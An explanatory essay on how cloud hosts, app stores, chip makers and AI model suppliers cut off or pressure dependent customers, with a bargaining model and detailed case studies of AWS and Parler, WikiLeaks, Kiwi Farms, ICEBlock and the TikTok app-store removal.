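# When cloud, app-store, chip and model suppliers cut off or pressure those who depend on them

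## Who depends on whom, and what makes a threat of cut-off work

Companies that sell cloud computing, app distribution, AI chips and AI models supply what other businesses need every day to operate. Sometimes a supplier cuts a customer off, as Amazon's cloud division did in January 2021 when it stopped hosting the social network Parler and the site went offline. At other times a supplier only threatens to stop, to change what a customer does. Governments put the same kind of pressure on suppliers, as the Pentagon did in 2026 with its ultimatum to the AI developer Anthropic.

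A *gatekeeper* is a supplier whose refusal to serve would stop or seriously hamper those who build on its service. A *downstream actor* is a company, agency or developer that needs such a service to reach its own users. A *chokepoint* is a point in the supply chain with few suppliers, where arranging a replacement takes a long time. Both conditions are necessary, because a customer that can switch suppliers in an afternoon has little to fear even if there are only three to choose from.

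### The layers between a chip and a user

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls one organisation "upstream" of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. Chip designers such as Nvidia are near the upstream end, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's accelerators (the processors that train and run AI models). A chip designer can refuse to sell, but more often it decides who receives scarce chips, how many and when, which is called *allocation*. According to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, data-centre operators then build the chips into racks of servers. Cloud providers sell access to these servers, and can withhold computing capacity, storage and hosting. Their contracts usually contain an *acceptable use policy*, which lists forbidden uses and lets the provider suspend customers who breach it.

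Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from the clouds. They can withhold mainly *API access* from application makers, meaning the use of a model that runs on the developer's servers. The developer can end this access at any time. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, gives up most of this power because it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. The application maker can close a user's account. The app store, which sits between the application and the phone, can decline to list an app, remove it or hold back its updates.

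The order is less tidy in practice. Cen and colleagues point out that one firm often fills several roles. A cloud provider may also train models and distribute applications, for instance, so a customer may be renting from its own competitor. Dependence also runs through intermediaries. The paper's data include ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reaching OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud, an arrangement that either American company could end. When Cen and colleagues ranked organisations by how far upstream they sit as suppliers, chip and infrastructure firms came out near the top and the US military and federal agencies near the bottom. The Pentagon is a customer in this ranking, as Uber is, but it has legal powers that Uber lacks, which is one reason to be careful about inferring power from position in the chain.

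Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares how concentrated supply is at each layer. A single firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators. The three largest cloud companies hold 63 percent of their market. The largest model provider has only 19 percent of usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Akimitsu also uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market. Cloud scores 1,410 and models about 1,150, both below the 1,800 at which US agencies call a market highly concentrated. The market for machines that print the most advanced chips scores 10,000 because only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

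These figures describe whole markets, and a particular customer can be stuck with one supplier even when the market offers others. OpenRouter's users have already arranged to switch between models, so its figures probably understate how tied other businesses are to one developer. Cloud customers have alternatives, but Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) calls switching providers difficult and costly. Model developers do face competition, and the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Whether that helps a given customer depends on how long it would need to rebuild its product around another developer's model.

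### Weaponized interdependence

Political scientists took the idea of a chokepoint from the study of sanctions. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) starts with the US decision in May 2018 to reimpose sanctions on Iran. Many of these sanctions applied to foreign firms that might have no presence in the United States. Washington could reach those firms because their payments ran through financial networks it could control.

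Farrell and Newman argue that a few hubs end up carrying most of a network's traffic because newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, and because many services become more valuable as more people use them. SWIFT, the Belgium-based cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, served roughly 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Leaving such a hub is hard because a bank that leaves alone can no longer reach the others. Although nobody designed these hubs for coercion, a state with jurisdiction over one can read what passes through it, which they call the "panopticon effect", or shut an adversary out, the "chokepoint effect".

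By their account, a state needs jurisdiction as well as laws and institutions that let it give the order. In financial messaging, the United States, acting with its European allies, could both collect information and cut others out of the network. In internet communications, it could collect information but had no domestic institutions for demanding that other countries be cut out.

Farrell and Newman wrote about states and treated companies mostly as hubs that states use to exert pressure. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the concept more broadly, so that any "actor" can exploit its position in a network for a bargaining advantage. Institutions matter differently for companies. A cloud provider can cut off a customer without a statute if its contract allows it or if it is willing to be sued. The OECD, drawing on a staff report by the US Federal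 Trade Commission, notes that partnerships with AI developers also give cloud providers sensitive technical and business information that others do not have.

Part of the theory fits web hosting poorly, though. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, but a website that changes hosts doesn't need other websites to move too. Hosting should therefore be a weaker chokepoint than payment messaging or an app store, where developers go because the phone owners are there.

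A company that others depend on can itself be pressured through what it depends on. In an example from the economist Maggiori (2026), the US government wants ASML to stop selling to Chinese chipmakers, which depend on it. The government threatens to impose the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. It is using ASML's dependence on that technology to put pressure on the chipmakers.

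### Refusing, threatening and favouring

A *cut-off* is the actual withdrawal of a service, whether the supplier calls it suspension, termination, removal or denial of access. The supplier may simply want to stop serving the customer. *Coercion* is a demand backed by a threat of cut-off or some other penalty. The supplier would rather keep the customer on changed terms, and if the coercion works, the service continues without interruption.

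A gatekeeper can favour some customers by supplying them more, sooner or at a better price, without refusing or threatening the rest. The OECD lists preferential access among the risks in the chip market and warns that selective access to the most capable models can favour large incumbents. An exclusive contract is close to a refusal, because rivals cannot buy what one customer has reserved.

The distinction between cut-off, coercion and favouritism matters mostly because each requires different proof. A cut-off is visible within minutes, and the dispute is over the reason for it. Proving coercion requires knowing what the supplier asked for and what it said would happen if the customer refused. Favouritism is the hardest to prove, because some customers have to wait whenever chips are scarce. Only a comparison of prices and delivery dates, which suppliers rarely publish, would show whether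 the supplier delayed a customer on purpose. A single dispute can also go through all three, as when a supplier first slows deliveries, then makes a demand, then closes the account.

A regulator can limit a supplier's power to refuse customers. Farrell and Newman recount how SWIFT turned away La Poste, the French post office, on the ground that it was not a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to open its network. More institutions then joined and came to depend on it.

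### A simple bargaining model

In *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) model a target's response to a threat as depending on its *outside option*, the best it can do if the relationship ends. The target complies only if complying leaves it better off than taking the punishment. Their models concern great powers, but the condition also applies to a supplier and its customer.

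The customer's loss from a cut-off, L, is its loss per day multiplied by its *replacement time*, the number of days until it works again through another supplier. The customer does not know whether the supplier means it, so let p be the chance it gives to the threat being carried out. It yields when

p × L > the cost of the demand.

The time a firm needs to replace its host greatly affects how large a demand it will accept. In an invented example, two firms would each lose $1 million for every day offline. One has made no preparations and would need 35 days to replace its host, so L is $35 million. The other keeps a standby host that can take over in two days, so L is $2 million. Both think there is an even chance that the host will cut them off, so p is one half. The unprepared firm will accept any demand that costs it less than $17.5 million, while the prepared firm's limit is $1 million.

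| What the host demands (invented) | Cost to the customer | Firm needing 35 days | Firm needing 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire more moderators | $0.5 million | Yields | Yields |
| Drop a product | $10 million | Yields | Refuses |
| Leave a national market | $20 million | Refuses | Refuses |

If the unprepared firm became certain that the host would act, its limit would rise to $35 million and it would leave the national market too. The prepared firm would still keep its product.

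This calculation leaves out the hosting bill, and Akimitsu explains why it should. A supplier can have far more leverage than the size of its bill would imply. If an input makes up 2 percent of a product's cost, a 10 percent rise in its price adds only about 0.2 percent to that cost, but without the input there is no product.

A supplier's threat is credible only if the supplier would gain more than it would lose by carrying it out. Suppose the invented host earns $4 million a year from the unprepared firm and expects that cutting it off would lose another $3 million, as other customers take fright and look for a second host. Removing the firm then has to be worth more than $7 million to the host. Because the customer has already refused the concession, that value can come only from being rid of the customer, showing others that the host enforces its terms, or satisfying a government that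 wants the customer gone. In Eichengreen's retelling, the economist Albert Hirschman described in 1945 how a dominant state could arrange its trade so that a disruption hurt its partner more than itself. A similar arrangement would reduce a supplier's loss from carrying out a threat, but the supplier would still need a reason to do so.

Customers can weaken a threat. Clayton and colleagues observe that targets do this both afterwards, by finding another supplier, and beforehand, by changing their plans because they see the threat coming. In the example, keeping a standby host lowers the most that a threat could extract by $16.5 million. If the firm puts the chance of such a threat at 2 percent a year, that protection is worth at most $330,000 a year. Running a duplicate system may well cost more, so going without one can be sensible even if it looks reckless after a threat has been made.

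The model is incomplete. Losses seldom build at an even daily rate, since users may come back after a weekend without service but leave permanently after a month. A customer that gives in and changes nothing else is also just as exposed the following year, so the harm from giving in includes whatever the supplier may demand next. A firm that expects a long dispute may therefore refuse even a demand that looks small.

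### Why the public record is skewed

If both sides judge the situation correctly, a threat of cut-off leaves little for outsiders to see. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) analyzes this for sanctions between states. When both sides have full information and can compromise on the demand, a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions does so at once, and a government never makes a threat that would fail. Sanctions are then imposed because one side misjudged the other's resolve, because the dispute allows no compromise, or because the target fears that conceding will weaken it in later disputes. Both sides also have reasons to keep a threat secret, since the target wants to hide that it gave in, and the government that made the threat wants to protect its gains or hide that it backed down.

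The standard collection of sanctions cases at the time contained 116 episodes, only five of which had ended at the threat stage. Drezner therefore turned to American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules, where official procedures recorded threats in writing. Of 195 episodes, 69 percent ended without sanctions. The United States won significant concessions in 66.7 percent of those, compared with 41.7 percent of the cases in which it imposed sanctions. The gap was widest for labour standards, where threats alone worked in 58 percent of 26 cases and imposed sanctions worked in none of seven. For trade barriers, the rates were 56 and 33 percent, a difference that narrowly missed even a loose test of statistical significance.

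Those percentages describe governments, so they don't measure how often a cloud company gets its way. The reasoning applies more strongly to companies, because a supplier can make a threat by phone, under a confidentiality clause, and no procedure requires it to write anything down. If a customer quietly drops a feature, an outsider can't tell whether it gave in or changed its mind, whereas a customer that refuses and sues produces a complaint, sworn statements and the supplier's letters as exhibits. Cen and colleagues, who based their map on more than 13,000 public documents, acknowledge that it omits private deals, and their data include more documents per relationship for disputes than for ordinary supply.

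Customers who fought are probably overrepresented in the known episodes. It is harder to say how much this distorts the success rate, because dropped threats may bias it the other way. Drezner notes that governments may drop threats they expect to fail before anyone hears of them, and suppliers presumably do too. Public cases are therefore weak evidence of how often threats work. They are much better evidence of how long replacement takes, since the dates on which a service stopped and came back are usually public.

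## How Amazon Web Services took Parler offline

Amazon Web Services (AWS) stopped hosting the social network Parler in the first minutes of 11 January 2021. Parler let users log in again on 15 February, 35 days later. The cut-off is unusually well documented because Parler sued AWS within hours, and both companies then gave the court emails, contract terms and sworn accounts of what each had told the other.

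John Matze co-founded Parler in 2018 as a more permissive alternative to Twitter. It removed few posts and relied on a "jury" of users to vote on reported ones. By January 2021 it had more than 15 million accounts and was popular with supporters of President Donald Trump.

### From the first complaint to the suspension

The main dates in this account come from Judge Barbara Rothstein's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, and the details come from the companies' filings. Parler accepted AWS's standard customer agreement in June 2018, which required it to ensure that its users' posts complied with AWS's acceptable use policy. That policy prohibits abusive, obscene or "otherwise objectionable" content.

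According to Amazon Web Services' *Opposition to Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2021), reports of violent threats on Parler reached the company in mid-November 2020. On 17 November, AWS sent Parler two examples and asked how it handled such posts. Over the next seven weeks, AWS reported more than 100 others to Parler, including calls to shoot police officers and assassinate political leaders. AWS complained that Parler removed some posts late or only after several reminders.

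Parler's *Complaint* (2021), from a second lawsuit that March, describes a friendlier relationship. It says that Parler had removed everything AWS flagged, and that on 7 January AWS told Parler to consider the latest complaint "resolved". AWS was also trying to sell Parler more services. It offered start-up finance in September 2020, and in November the two companies discussed moving Parler to Amazon's own database software, which would have made leaving AWS harder. Both companies' accounts can be true, because AWS's sales staff may have wanted a growing customer while the people who read abuse reports were losing patience.

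After Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January, Twitter and Facebook banned him, and people who expected him to move to Parler rushed to join it. Parler's software faltered under the load, and a backlog of about 26,000 reported posts built up. Matze (2021), in *Declaration of John Matze, Jr. in Support of Parler's Motion*, swore that the backlog built up in only seven hours on 8 January, at about one report a second, and that Parler had cut it to under 1,000 by 13 January. AWS took the backlog as proof that Parler could not police itself. The reports were user complaints, so the posts were not necessarily violent, but Parler conceded to the court that the material "potentially encouraged violence".

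That evening Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, publicly urged Amazon to deny Parler service until 21 January, the day after the presidential inauguration, unless Parler committed to removing posts that incited violence around the event. AWS's notice reached Parler the next day, Saturday 9 January, at 5:19 pm Pacific time. AWS wrote that Parler had no effective process for complying with its terms, and cited 98 posts. It said it would suspend the account at 11:59 pm on Sunday, which gave Parler 30 hours and 40 minutes to find another host. AWS promised to preserve Parler's data and help with the move.

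On a call on Sunday night, Matze told AWS that Parler would start screening posts before publication, and he raised the possibility of buying Amazon's software for recognising violent images. By his account, the AWS team replied that it was ending the relationship permanently. AWS was no longer making a demand that Parler could meet, so this was a cut-off rather than coercion. Any chance to yield would have come earlier, but Matze swore that nobody at AWS had told Parler before 8 January that its moderation might breach the contract. If so, Parler could not have weighed the consequences of refusing before then.

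Amazon Web Services (AWS) told a US senator that its staff usually try to disable only the resource that holds prohibited content, but it suspended everything Parler ran on AWS. A narrower suspension may have been impractical, since a social network's violent and harmless posts usually sit in the same databases.

### Why the 30-day clause did not help

On the morning of 11 January, Parler asked the federal court in Seattle to make AWS restore its service while the lawsuit went on. To get this preliminary injunction, Parler had to show that it would probably win the case, that it would probably suffer harm money could not repair, and that fairness and the public interest favoured an order.

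Parler's contract claim rested on section 7.2(b)(i) of the customer agreement. That clause allows either party to terminate if the other commits a material breach and does not cure it within 30 days of receiving notice, but AWS had given Parler little more than a day.

The next clause, section 7.2(b)(ii), lets AWS terminate the agreement "immediately upon notice" whenever it has the right to suspend the customer under section 6. Section 6 lets AWS suspend a customer immediately upon notice for several reasons, including when AWS determines that the customer is in breach. A customer breaches the agreement if its users' posts violate the acceptable use policy. So a single prohibited post could give AWS the right to suspend the customer, and therefore to terminate the agreement without allowing time to cure the breach.

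Parler did not deny that its users had posted such material. It argued only that AWS owed it notice and 30 days, and Rothstein observed that Parler had not even acknowledged section 7.2(b)(ii). AWS maintained that it had suspended the account, not terminated it, while Parler argued that AWS's offer to help move its data proved a termination. Rothstein did not need to settle this, because AWS could do either on the same grounds. She found that Parler had not shown it was likely to win.

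Parler did not properly address the immediate-termination clause until its March complaint. Its lawyers argued that if AWS could terminate immediately for any breach, it would never need the 30-day clause, and that courts avoid readings that leave part of a contract without effect. This argument is reasonable, but the 30-day clause applies to "either party", while only AWS may terminate immediately. A customer that wants to terminate because AWS has broken the agreement still has to wait 30 days, so the clause does have a use, though it gives the customer almost no protection.

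The lawyers also called it unreasonable to read "ensure" as a promise that no user would ever post anything prohibited. No social network could keep such a promise, and AWS had known since 2018 that Parler reviewed posts only after publication. On AWS's reading, every large social network it hosts is in breach nearly all the time, and AWS chooses when to act. Rothstein had not seen any of these arguments in this form when she ruled.

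Hosting agreements like AWS's routinely reserve the right to suspend or terminate service over content, according to *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a post by Venkat Balasubramani and law professor Eric Goldman on Goldman's blog. Goldman adds that the networks supplying AWS's internet connections probably impose similar rules on AWS. Balasubramani thought the contract ruling "felt unfair" because a notice period ought to bind both sides unless something exceptional has happened. He also noted that it is usually hard to get a platform to take down content that plainly breaks its rules, and he doubted that AWS treated Parler as it treated other customers.

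If AWS had given Parler 30 days' notice on 9 January, it would have hosted the site until 8 February. If Parler had still taken the same time to find a new host, it would have been offline for about one week instead of five. But the violent posts would also have stayed on AWS's servers through the inauguration on 20 January, which AWS was unwilling to risk.

### The claims about Twitter

Parler also alleged that AWS had acted to protect Twitter from a rival. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so Parler had to show an agreement between AWS and Twitter. It offered no evidence of one. An AWS executive swore to knowing of no discussions about Parler between the two companies.

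Parler asked the court to infer that AWS had a hidden motive, because "Hang Mike Pence" had trended on Twitter and AWS had not acted against Twitter. This argument failed on the facts because AWS did not host Twitter's feed. The companies had signed a contract for that in December 2020, but the work had not begun, so AWS had no tweets to take offline. Twitter already bought other services from AWS, including storage and delivery for images, videos and advertising, according to a press release that Parler quoted in its second complaint. Rothstein's statement that AWS did not host Twitter was therefore slightly too broad, but the posts Parler complained about were in the feed, which AWS did not host.

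The third claim was that AWS had wrongfully interfered with Parler's relationships with its users and advertisers. Under Washington state law, Parler had to prove that AWS acted for an improper purpose or used improper means, and a company that exercises its legal rights in good faith does neither. The judge's finding that AWS was probably acting within its contract left this claim weak. Parler's theory that AWS wanted to deny Trump a platform rested mainly on timing and an AWS representative's repeated questions about whether he would join Parler.

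Parler told the court that it faced "extinction". Rothstein accepted that being driven out of business can count as irreparable harm, but AWS disputed that this was likely, and she did not decide whether it was. She noted Parler's admission that damages could compensate for much of the harm. She also emphatically rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured making AWS host violent content so soon after the riot.

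The judge's order of 21 January was preliminary. It came before either side had to hand over internal documents, and it left Parler free to continue the case. The ruling is good evidence that such a contract does little to protect a customer in the first days after a cut-off. It is much weaker evidence about AWS's motives, which the court had hardly begun to examine.

### Thirty-five days to find another host

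On the evening of the notice, Matze posted that Parler would be running again after less than 12 hours of downtime. He also wrote that it had prepared for such an event by never relying on Amazon's proprietary infrastructure. But in its March complaint, Parler claimed that its apps and website were written to work with AWS's technology and that moving them required extensive work. Matze was reassuring users and the lawyers were claiming damages, so each had a reason to exaggerate. Matze's account of the November database talks suggests that Parler's software was still fairly portable.

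Parler's bigger problem was finding another host. It told the court that it had approached six other providers and that all had refused, according to *Parler loses early legal battle* (Rosenblatt, 2021). Executives told The New York Times (2021) that the hosts feared either a public-relations backlash or a cyberattack. Matze told the court that Parler also lacked the resources to run its own servers, according to KVIA's *How Parler is trying to get back online*.

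AWS had only about a third of the global cloud market at the time, according to an estimate in Reason (2021), but the other suppliers that refused to serve Parler were not alternatives to AWS.

About a week after the suspension, Parler put up a page with a message from Matze and notes from supporters. Users could not log in or post, and The New York Times judged the page simple enough to run from a single laptop. Hackers were trying to overwhelm it with traffic, so Parler paid DDoS-Guard, a Russian company, to protect it. Soon afterward, Vice reported that the body that allocates internet addresses in Latin America was revoking more than 8,000 of DDoS-Guard's addresses.

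The network itself returned in reduced form on Monday 15 February, after 35 days offline. Its new host was SkySilk, a small cloud company near Los Angeles, whose chief executive, Kevin Matossian, confirmed the arrangement to the broadcaster NPR and presented it as a defence of free speech. In WHYY's *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host*, NPR's reporter described a site that ran very slowly, took no new users and did not seem to work on phones. SiliconANGLE's *Right-leaning social network Parler is back online after finding new web host* (2021) noted that posts from before the shutdown were missing.

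Parler's new hosting arrangement was also less secure than it looked. Its host, SkySilk, owned no data centres and rented space in other companies' buildings, according to the data-centre trade publication DCD. When DCD traced Parler to an address used by the data-centre operator QuadraNet, the operator's chief executive denied that Parler was in any of its facilities but would not confirm whether SkySilk was a customer. Parler's interim chief executive announced that the company no longer relied on "so-called 'Big Tech'", but its host still depended on landlords who might prefer not to be associated with Parler.

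### What the other suppliers' departures added

AWS was one of many companies that dropped Parler within a few days. Google removed Parler's app on 8 January, and Apple removed it on 9 January. Matze listed several other companies in his declaration, and each loss hurt Parler in a different way.

| Supplier | What it withdrew | What Parler lost |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Servers, storage and related services | The whole network, for every user |
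| Apple and Google | Listings in their app stores | Nearly all new phone users |
| Slack | Workplace messaging | The channel for coordinating almost 600 jurors |
| Stripe and American Express | Card payments | A way to collect revenue |
| ScyllaDB | Support for its main database, after 30 days' notice | Specialist help and software |
| Flurry | App statistics | Information on how people used the app |

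Only AWS's withdrawal explains why the site disappeared on 11 January. Removal from the app stores made it "nearly impossible" for new users to download the app (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). Existing users could still have posted if the servers had been running. Parler could also have kept running without Stripe or Slack, though it would have been poorer and less orderly. ScyllaDB gave 30 days' notice, which AWS did not, so ScyllaDB's departure cannot have caused the shutdown, though it must have complicated the rebuilding.

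The length of the outage is harder to explain. If other hosts had been willing and Matze's forecast had been right, Parler would have been back in half a day. The outage lasted 70 times longer. Parler spent some of that time rebuilding, but other companies had first refused to work with it. Matze blamed the refusals on AWS's public accusations, and some evidence supports him. By his account, Slack cited AWS's decision when it left, and ScyllaDB wrote that it could not continue even if the accusations by AWS and the media were "only partially true".

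Other hosts had their own reasons to refuse Parler, however, and might have done so even if AWS had dropped it quietly. They had seen the riot on television, Google had acted the day before AWS gave notice, and anyone who took Parler on could expect the same attacks. Parler's lawyers also accused AWS of guiding hackers to Parler's backup data centres by leaving a service that directs web traffic switched on for some hours. They alleged that this was deliberate, but offered no evidence beyond the fact that it happened.

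By itself, AWS could have kept Parler offline for roughly as long as it takes to move to a willing competitor. The outage lasted five weeks because many companies decided in the same week not to serve Parler. No evidence in the case showed that they had coordinated, and the publicity was probably enough to explain their decisions.

### The second lawsuit and the company's later years

Parler dropped the federal case with its *Plaintiff's Notice of Voluntary Dismissal Without Prejudice*, which left it free to sue again. On 2 March it sued in a Washington state court, making 15 claims that included defamation, breach of contract and political discrimination under a Seattle ordinance. It now wanted damages and no longer asked for its hosting back. Parler had by then been back online for two weeks. Government Technology's *Conservative Social Media Platform Moves to Sue Amazon* pointed out that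 this undercut Parler's earlier claim that Amazon had killed the business.

*Catching Up on the Parler v. AWS Dispute* (2021), Balasubramani's post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that Parler left out federal claims to get before a state judge, who might be more willing to let the case reach the stage where AWS would have to hand over documents. AWS moved the case to federal court before Parler had formally served it. The Chronicle reported that Rothstein sent it back to King County Superior Court after months of argument. Parler could still win damages there, but it had already spent weeks offline.

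It is hard to establish how many users Parler permanently lost. In its complaint, Parler claimed to have lost "tens of millions of current and prospective future users" for good. Most of those must have been prospective, since Parler had just over 12 million existing users according to the same document. On its return, Parler announced that it had 20 million users, more than before the shutdown, even though it was not yet accepting new ones. These figures seem to count accounts in different ways, and none shows how many people still used the site. Parler argued more convincingly in the complaint that the shutdown did damage because people who wanted an alternative to Twitter that January joined other networks and had little reason to move again.

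Parler's board dismissed Matze in early February after a dispute that he said was over how far to regulate speech. The relaunched site had new rules under which software and human moderators would remove incitement. These changes were close to what AWS had been asking for, but AWS gained nothing from them because it had already ended the relationship. In 2022 Parler's owners bought a cloud company, Dynascale, which reduced the risk of another eviction but did not bring back an audience. The media company Starboard bought Parler in April 2023 and took the site down, and new owners revived it in 2024. By then Trump had his own network and Elon Musk had bought Twitter, so the five weeks offline can explain only part of Parler's decline.

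### WikiLeaks and Kiwi Farms

Amazon had removed a politically awkward customer before Parler. WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, moved onto Amazon's servers in late November 2010 while attackers were flooding its Swedish host with traffic. Staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, asked Amazon about hosting the site, and on 1 December Amazon stopped hosting it. Amazon denied that the inquiry was the reason and cited its terms, which required customers to hold the rights to whatever they published.

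WikiLeaks was back online within hours because it had a Swedish host to move to and its site was mostly files that any server could hand out, whereas Parler had to run a live database for millions of people. When the company that directed traffic to wikileaks.org withdrew a day later, WikiLeaks switched to a Swiss address, and supporters soon put copies on more than 1,000 other servers. The payment companies did far more damage, because supporters could not build a substitute for the card networks. PayPal, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling donations that same month, and in October 2011 WikiLeaks suspended publishing, saying that it had lost 95 percent of its revenue.

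Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organised harassment campaigns against individuals, relied on Cloudflare to filter out attack traffic before it reached the site. On 31 August 2022, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, argued that such protection should not be withdrawn over a site's content. Three days later, Cloudflare blocked the forum, citing an immediate threat to human life. Cloudflare was not the forum's host, so the forum kept its servers and data, but any attacker could now knock it offline. It turned to DDoS-Guard, which had protected Parler the year before, but DDoS-Guard dropped it within days.

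Outages continued for several weeks as other suppliers withdrew in turn. The Cambridge researchers Vu, Hutchings and Anderson later measured the result in *No Easy Way Out*. The forum survived, and most of its traffic returned to its main address once the campaign against it weakened, but its active users, posts and visits had all fallen by about half.

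## How Apple and Google remove apps, and who asks them to

Removing an app from a store stops new installations but leaves the copies people already have. Parler's users could still open the app after Google and Apple removed it, until Amazon turned off the servers. An app with working servers can keep working for months after it is removed, though it loses users as they replace their phones and as the last version becomes outdated.

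### What happens to the installed copies

In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an iPhone app for reporting sightings of agents from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Apple's notice to the developer, Joshua Aaron, appears in the *Amended Complaint* (2026) that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, filed with Aaron's other lawyers. Existing users would keep the app, but anyone who deleted it could not download it again or restore it from a backup. Apple also blocked in-app purchases, cancelled any subscriptions and closed the channel for test versions.

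Aaron could no longer fix security flaws or issue updates, including one he had planned for that month. He says he lost his own copy when he replaced his iPhone. The end of subscriptions would hurt a paid app much sooner than the lack of updates would.

Apple and Google can also disable apps on people's phones, but they normally do this only to malware. They did not do it to Parler, TikTok or ICEBlock.

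A removed app's other routes to users depend on the phone and the country.

| Phone | Installing from outside the official store | Control the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone in the United States | Not possible in practice, though websites still work in the browser | Apple approves every app |
| iPhone in the European Union | Possible since 2024 from rival stores, and from some developers' own sites | Apple must still check and sign each app |
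| Android phone | Possible from rival stores or a file on a website | Google can warn users and block apps it considers harmful |

Apple allowed iPhone apps from outside its App Store in Europe because the EU's Digital Markets Act required it to, and it made similar changes in Japan in December 2025. Apple checks these apps less extensively than those in the App Store, but it can still block them. In 2025, citing sanctions rules, it withdrew its approval from iTorrent, a file-sharing app that Europeans could get through the rival store AltStore.

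Android, by contrast, is becoming somewhat more restrictive. In August 2025 Google announced that Android phones would start requiring apps to come from developers who had registered their identity, wherever the user got the app. It scheduled the change for September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and from 2027 in other countries. After developers objected, Google promised that users could still install apps from unregistered developers through a slower process with warnings. A developer who angers Google could therefore find it harder than before, though still possible, to get apps to users outside the store.

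A website is the simplest substitute for a removed app. In 2019 Apple removed HKmap Live, which Hong Kong protesters used to follow police movements, but iPhone owners could still add its website to their home screens. Tsai (2025), in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*, pointed out that ICEBlock had neither a website nor an Android version, so removal would eventually put an end to it.

Most disagreements between Apple and developers end before any removal. Apple (2021) told two members of Congress that it reviewed more than 100,000 submissions a week and rejected about 40 percent. Developers then made the required changes to about 80 percent of the rejected apps, or about 32,000 a week. This shows that developers routinely do what Apple asks, but it doesn't measure political control, because most of the apps had bugs or crashed.

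### What Parler changed to get back in

Google suspended Parler from its Play store on 8 January 2021, citing posts inciting violence and its rule that apps must moderate users' posts. It said the suspension would last until Parler dealt with the problem.

Before taking action, Apple told Parler on 8 January to remove certain posts and anything like them, and to explain how it would improve its moderation. It gave Parler 24 hours because it had already complained several times and considered the violations egregious. Apple relied on two of its guidelines. Guideline 1.1.1 forbids offensive or discriminatory content, including material likely to humiliate, intimidate or harm a targeted person or group. Guideline 1.2 requires an app with user posts to filter objectionable material, respond to reports in good time, provide a way to block abusive users and publish contact details.

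Parler's reply did not satisfy Apple, which removed the app on 9 January. Apple maintained that it had not consulted Google or Amazon.

Apple and Parler talked for months. Apple rejected a revised app in early 2021 after its reviewers still found Nazi symbols and racist posts. On 14 April it told Parler that the next version would pass, and on 19 April it made the decision public. Morris (2021), in *Far-right social media app Parler is coming back to the App Store*, described this as the end of a three-month absence, but Parler did not release the app until 17 May, 128 days after the removal.

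Reports differed over what Parler had conceded. According to Fox 13's *Apple to return Parler to App Store* (2021), Parler had agreed to filter objectionable material and provide a way to block abusive users, which guideline 1.2 already required in almost the same words. Competition Policy International's *Apple to let Parler back on the App Store* described improvements in detecting and moderating hate speech and incitement. Apple referred in its letter to "proposed updates" but did not list them.

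The released iPhone app hid posts that Parler's new moderation software had labelled as hate. People using Parler's website or Android app could still click through the label and read them. Apple had changed what the iPhone app showed without making Parler stop publishing the posts.

Parler made a real concession, though a narrower one than "Parler agreed to moderate" implies. Apple obtained it because, unlike Amazon, it had still given Parler the chance to meet its demand.

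Google did not readmit Parler until 2 September 2022, almost 20 months after suspending it, once Parler had accepted the moderation that Google Play's rules require. It probably took that long partly because Parler needed Google less than it needed Apple. Android owners could install the app from Parler's own site, so the suspension only made the app somewhat less convenient to get and less visible, while iPhone owners could use Parler only in a browser.

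Senator Mike Lee and Representative Ken Buck wrote to Apple on 31 March to demand an explanation, and Apple approved Parler's app two weeks later. Apple attributed its decision to changes Parler had made, and the dates alone don't show whether the letter sped up the decision.

### TikTok and the $5,000 penalty

Apple and Google removed Parler from their stores because they judged that it had broken their rules. They removed TikTok in January 2025 because Congress had made it illegal to distribute the app.

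The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, passed in April 2024, gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business. Without a sale by then, app stores could not distribute or update TikTok in the United States, and hosting companies could not support it. Using the app remained legal. A store or host that broke the law faced a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each user who got access to the app through it. TikTok had roughly 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was $850 billion.

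The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January. In its last days, Joe Biden's administration indicated that it would leave enforcement to Donald Trump, but TikTok said this would not reassure the companies it depended on. Late on 18 January TikTok shut down its American service, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. They also removed ByteDance's other apps and Marvel Snap, a card game from the Californian studio Second Dinner. The game was included because a ByteDance subsidiary published it.

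On 19 January, Trump promised on social media that companies that had kept TikTok running would face no liability. TikTok's service came back that day after about half a day offline. Its hosts had accepted a very large legal risk by relying on his promise, since he would not become president until the next day.

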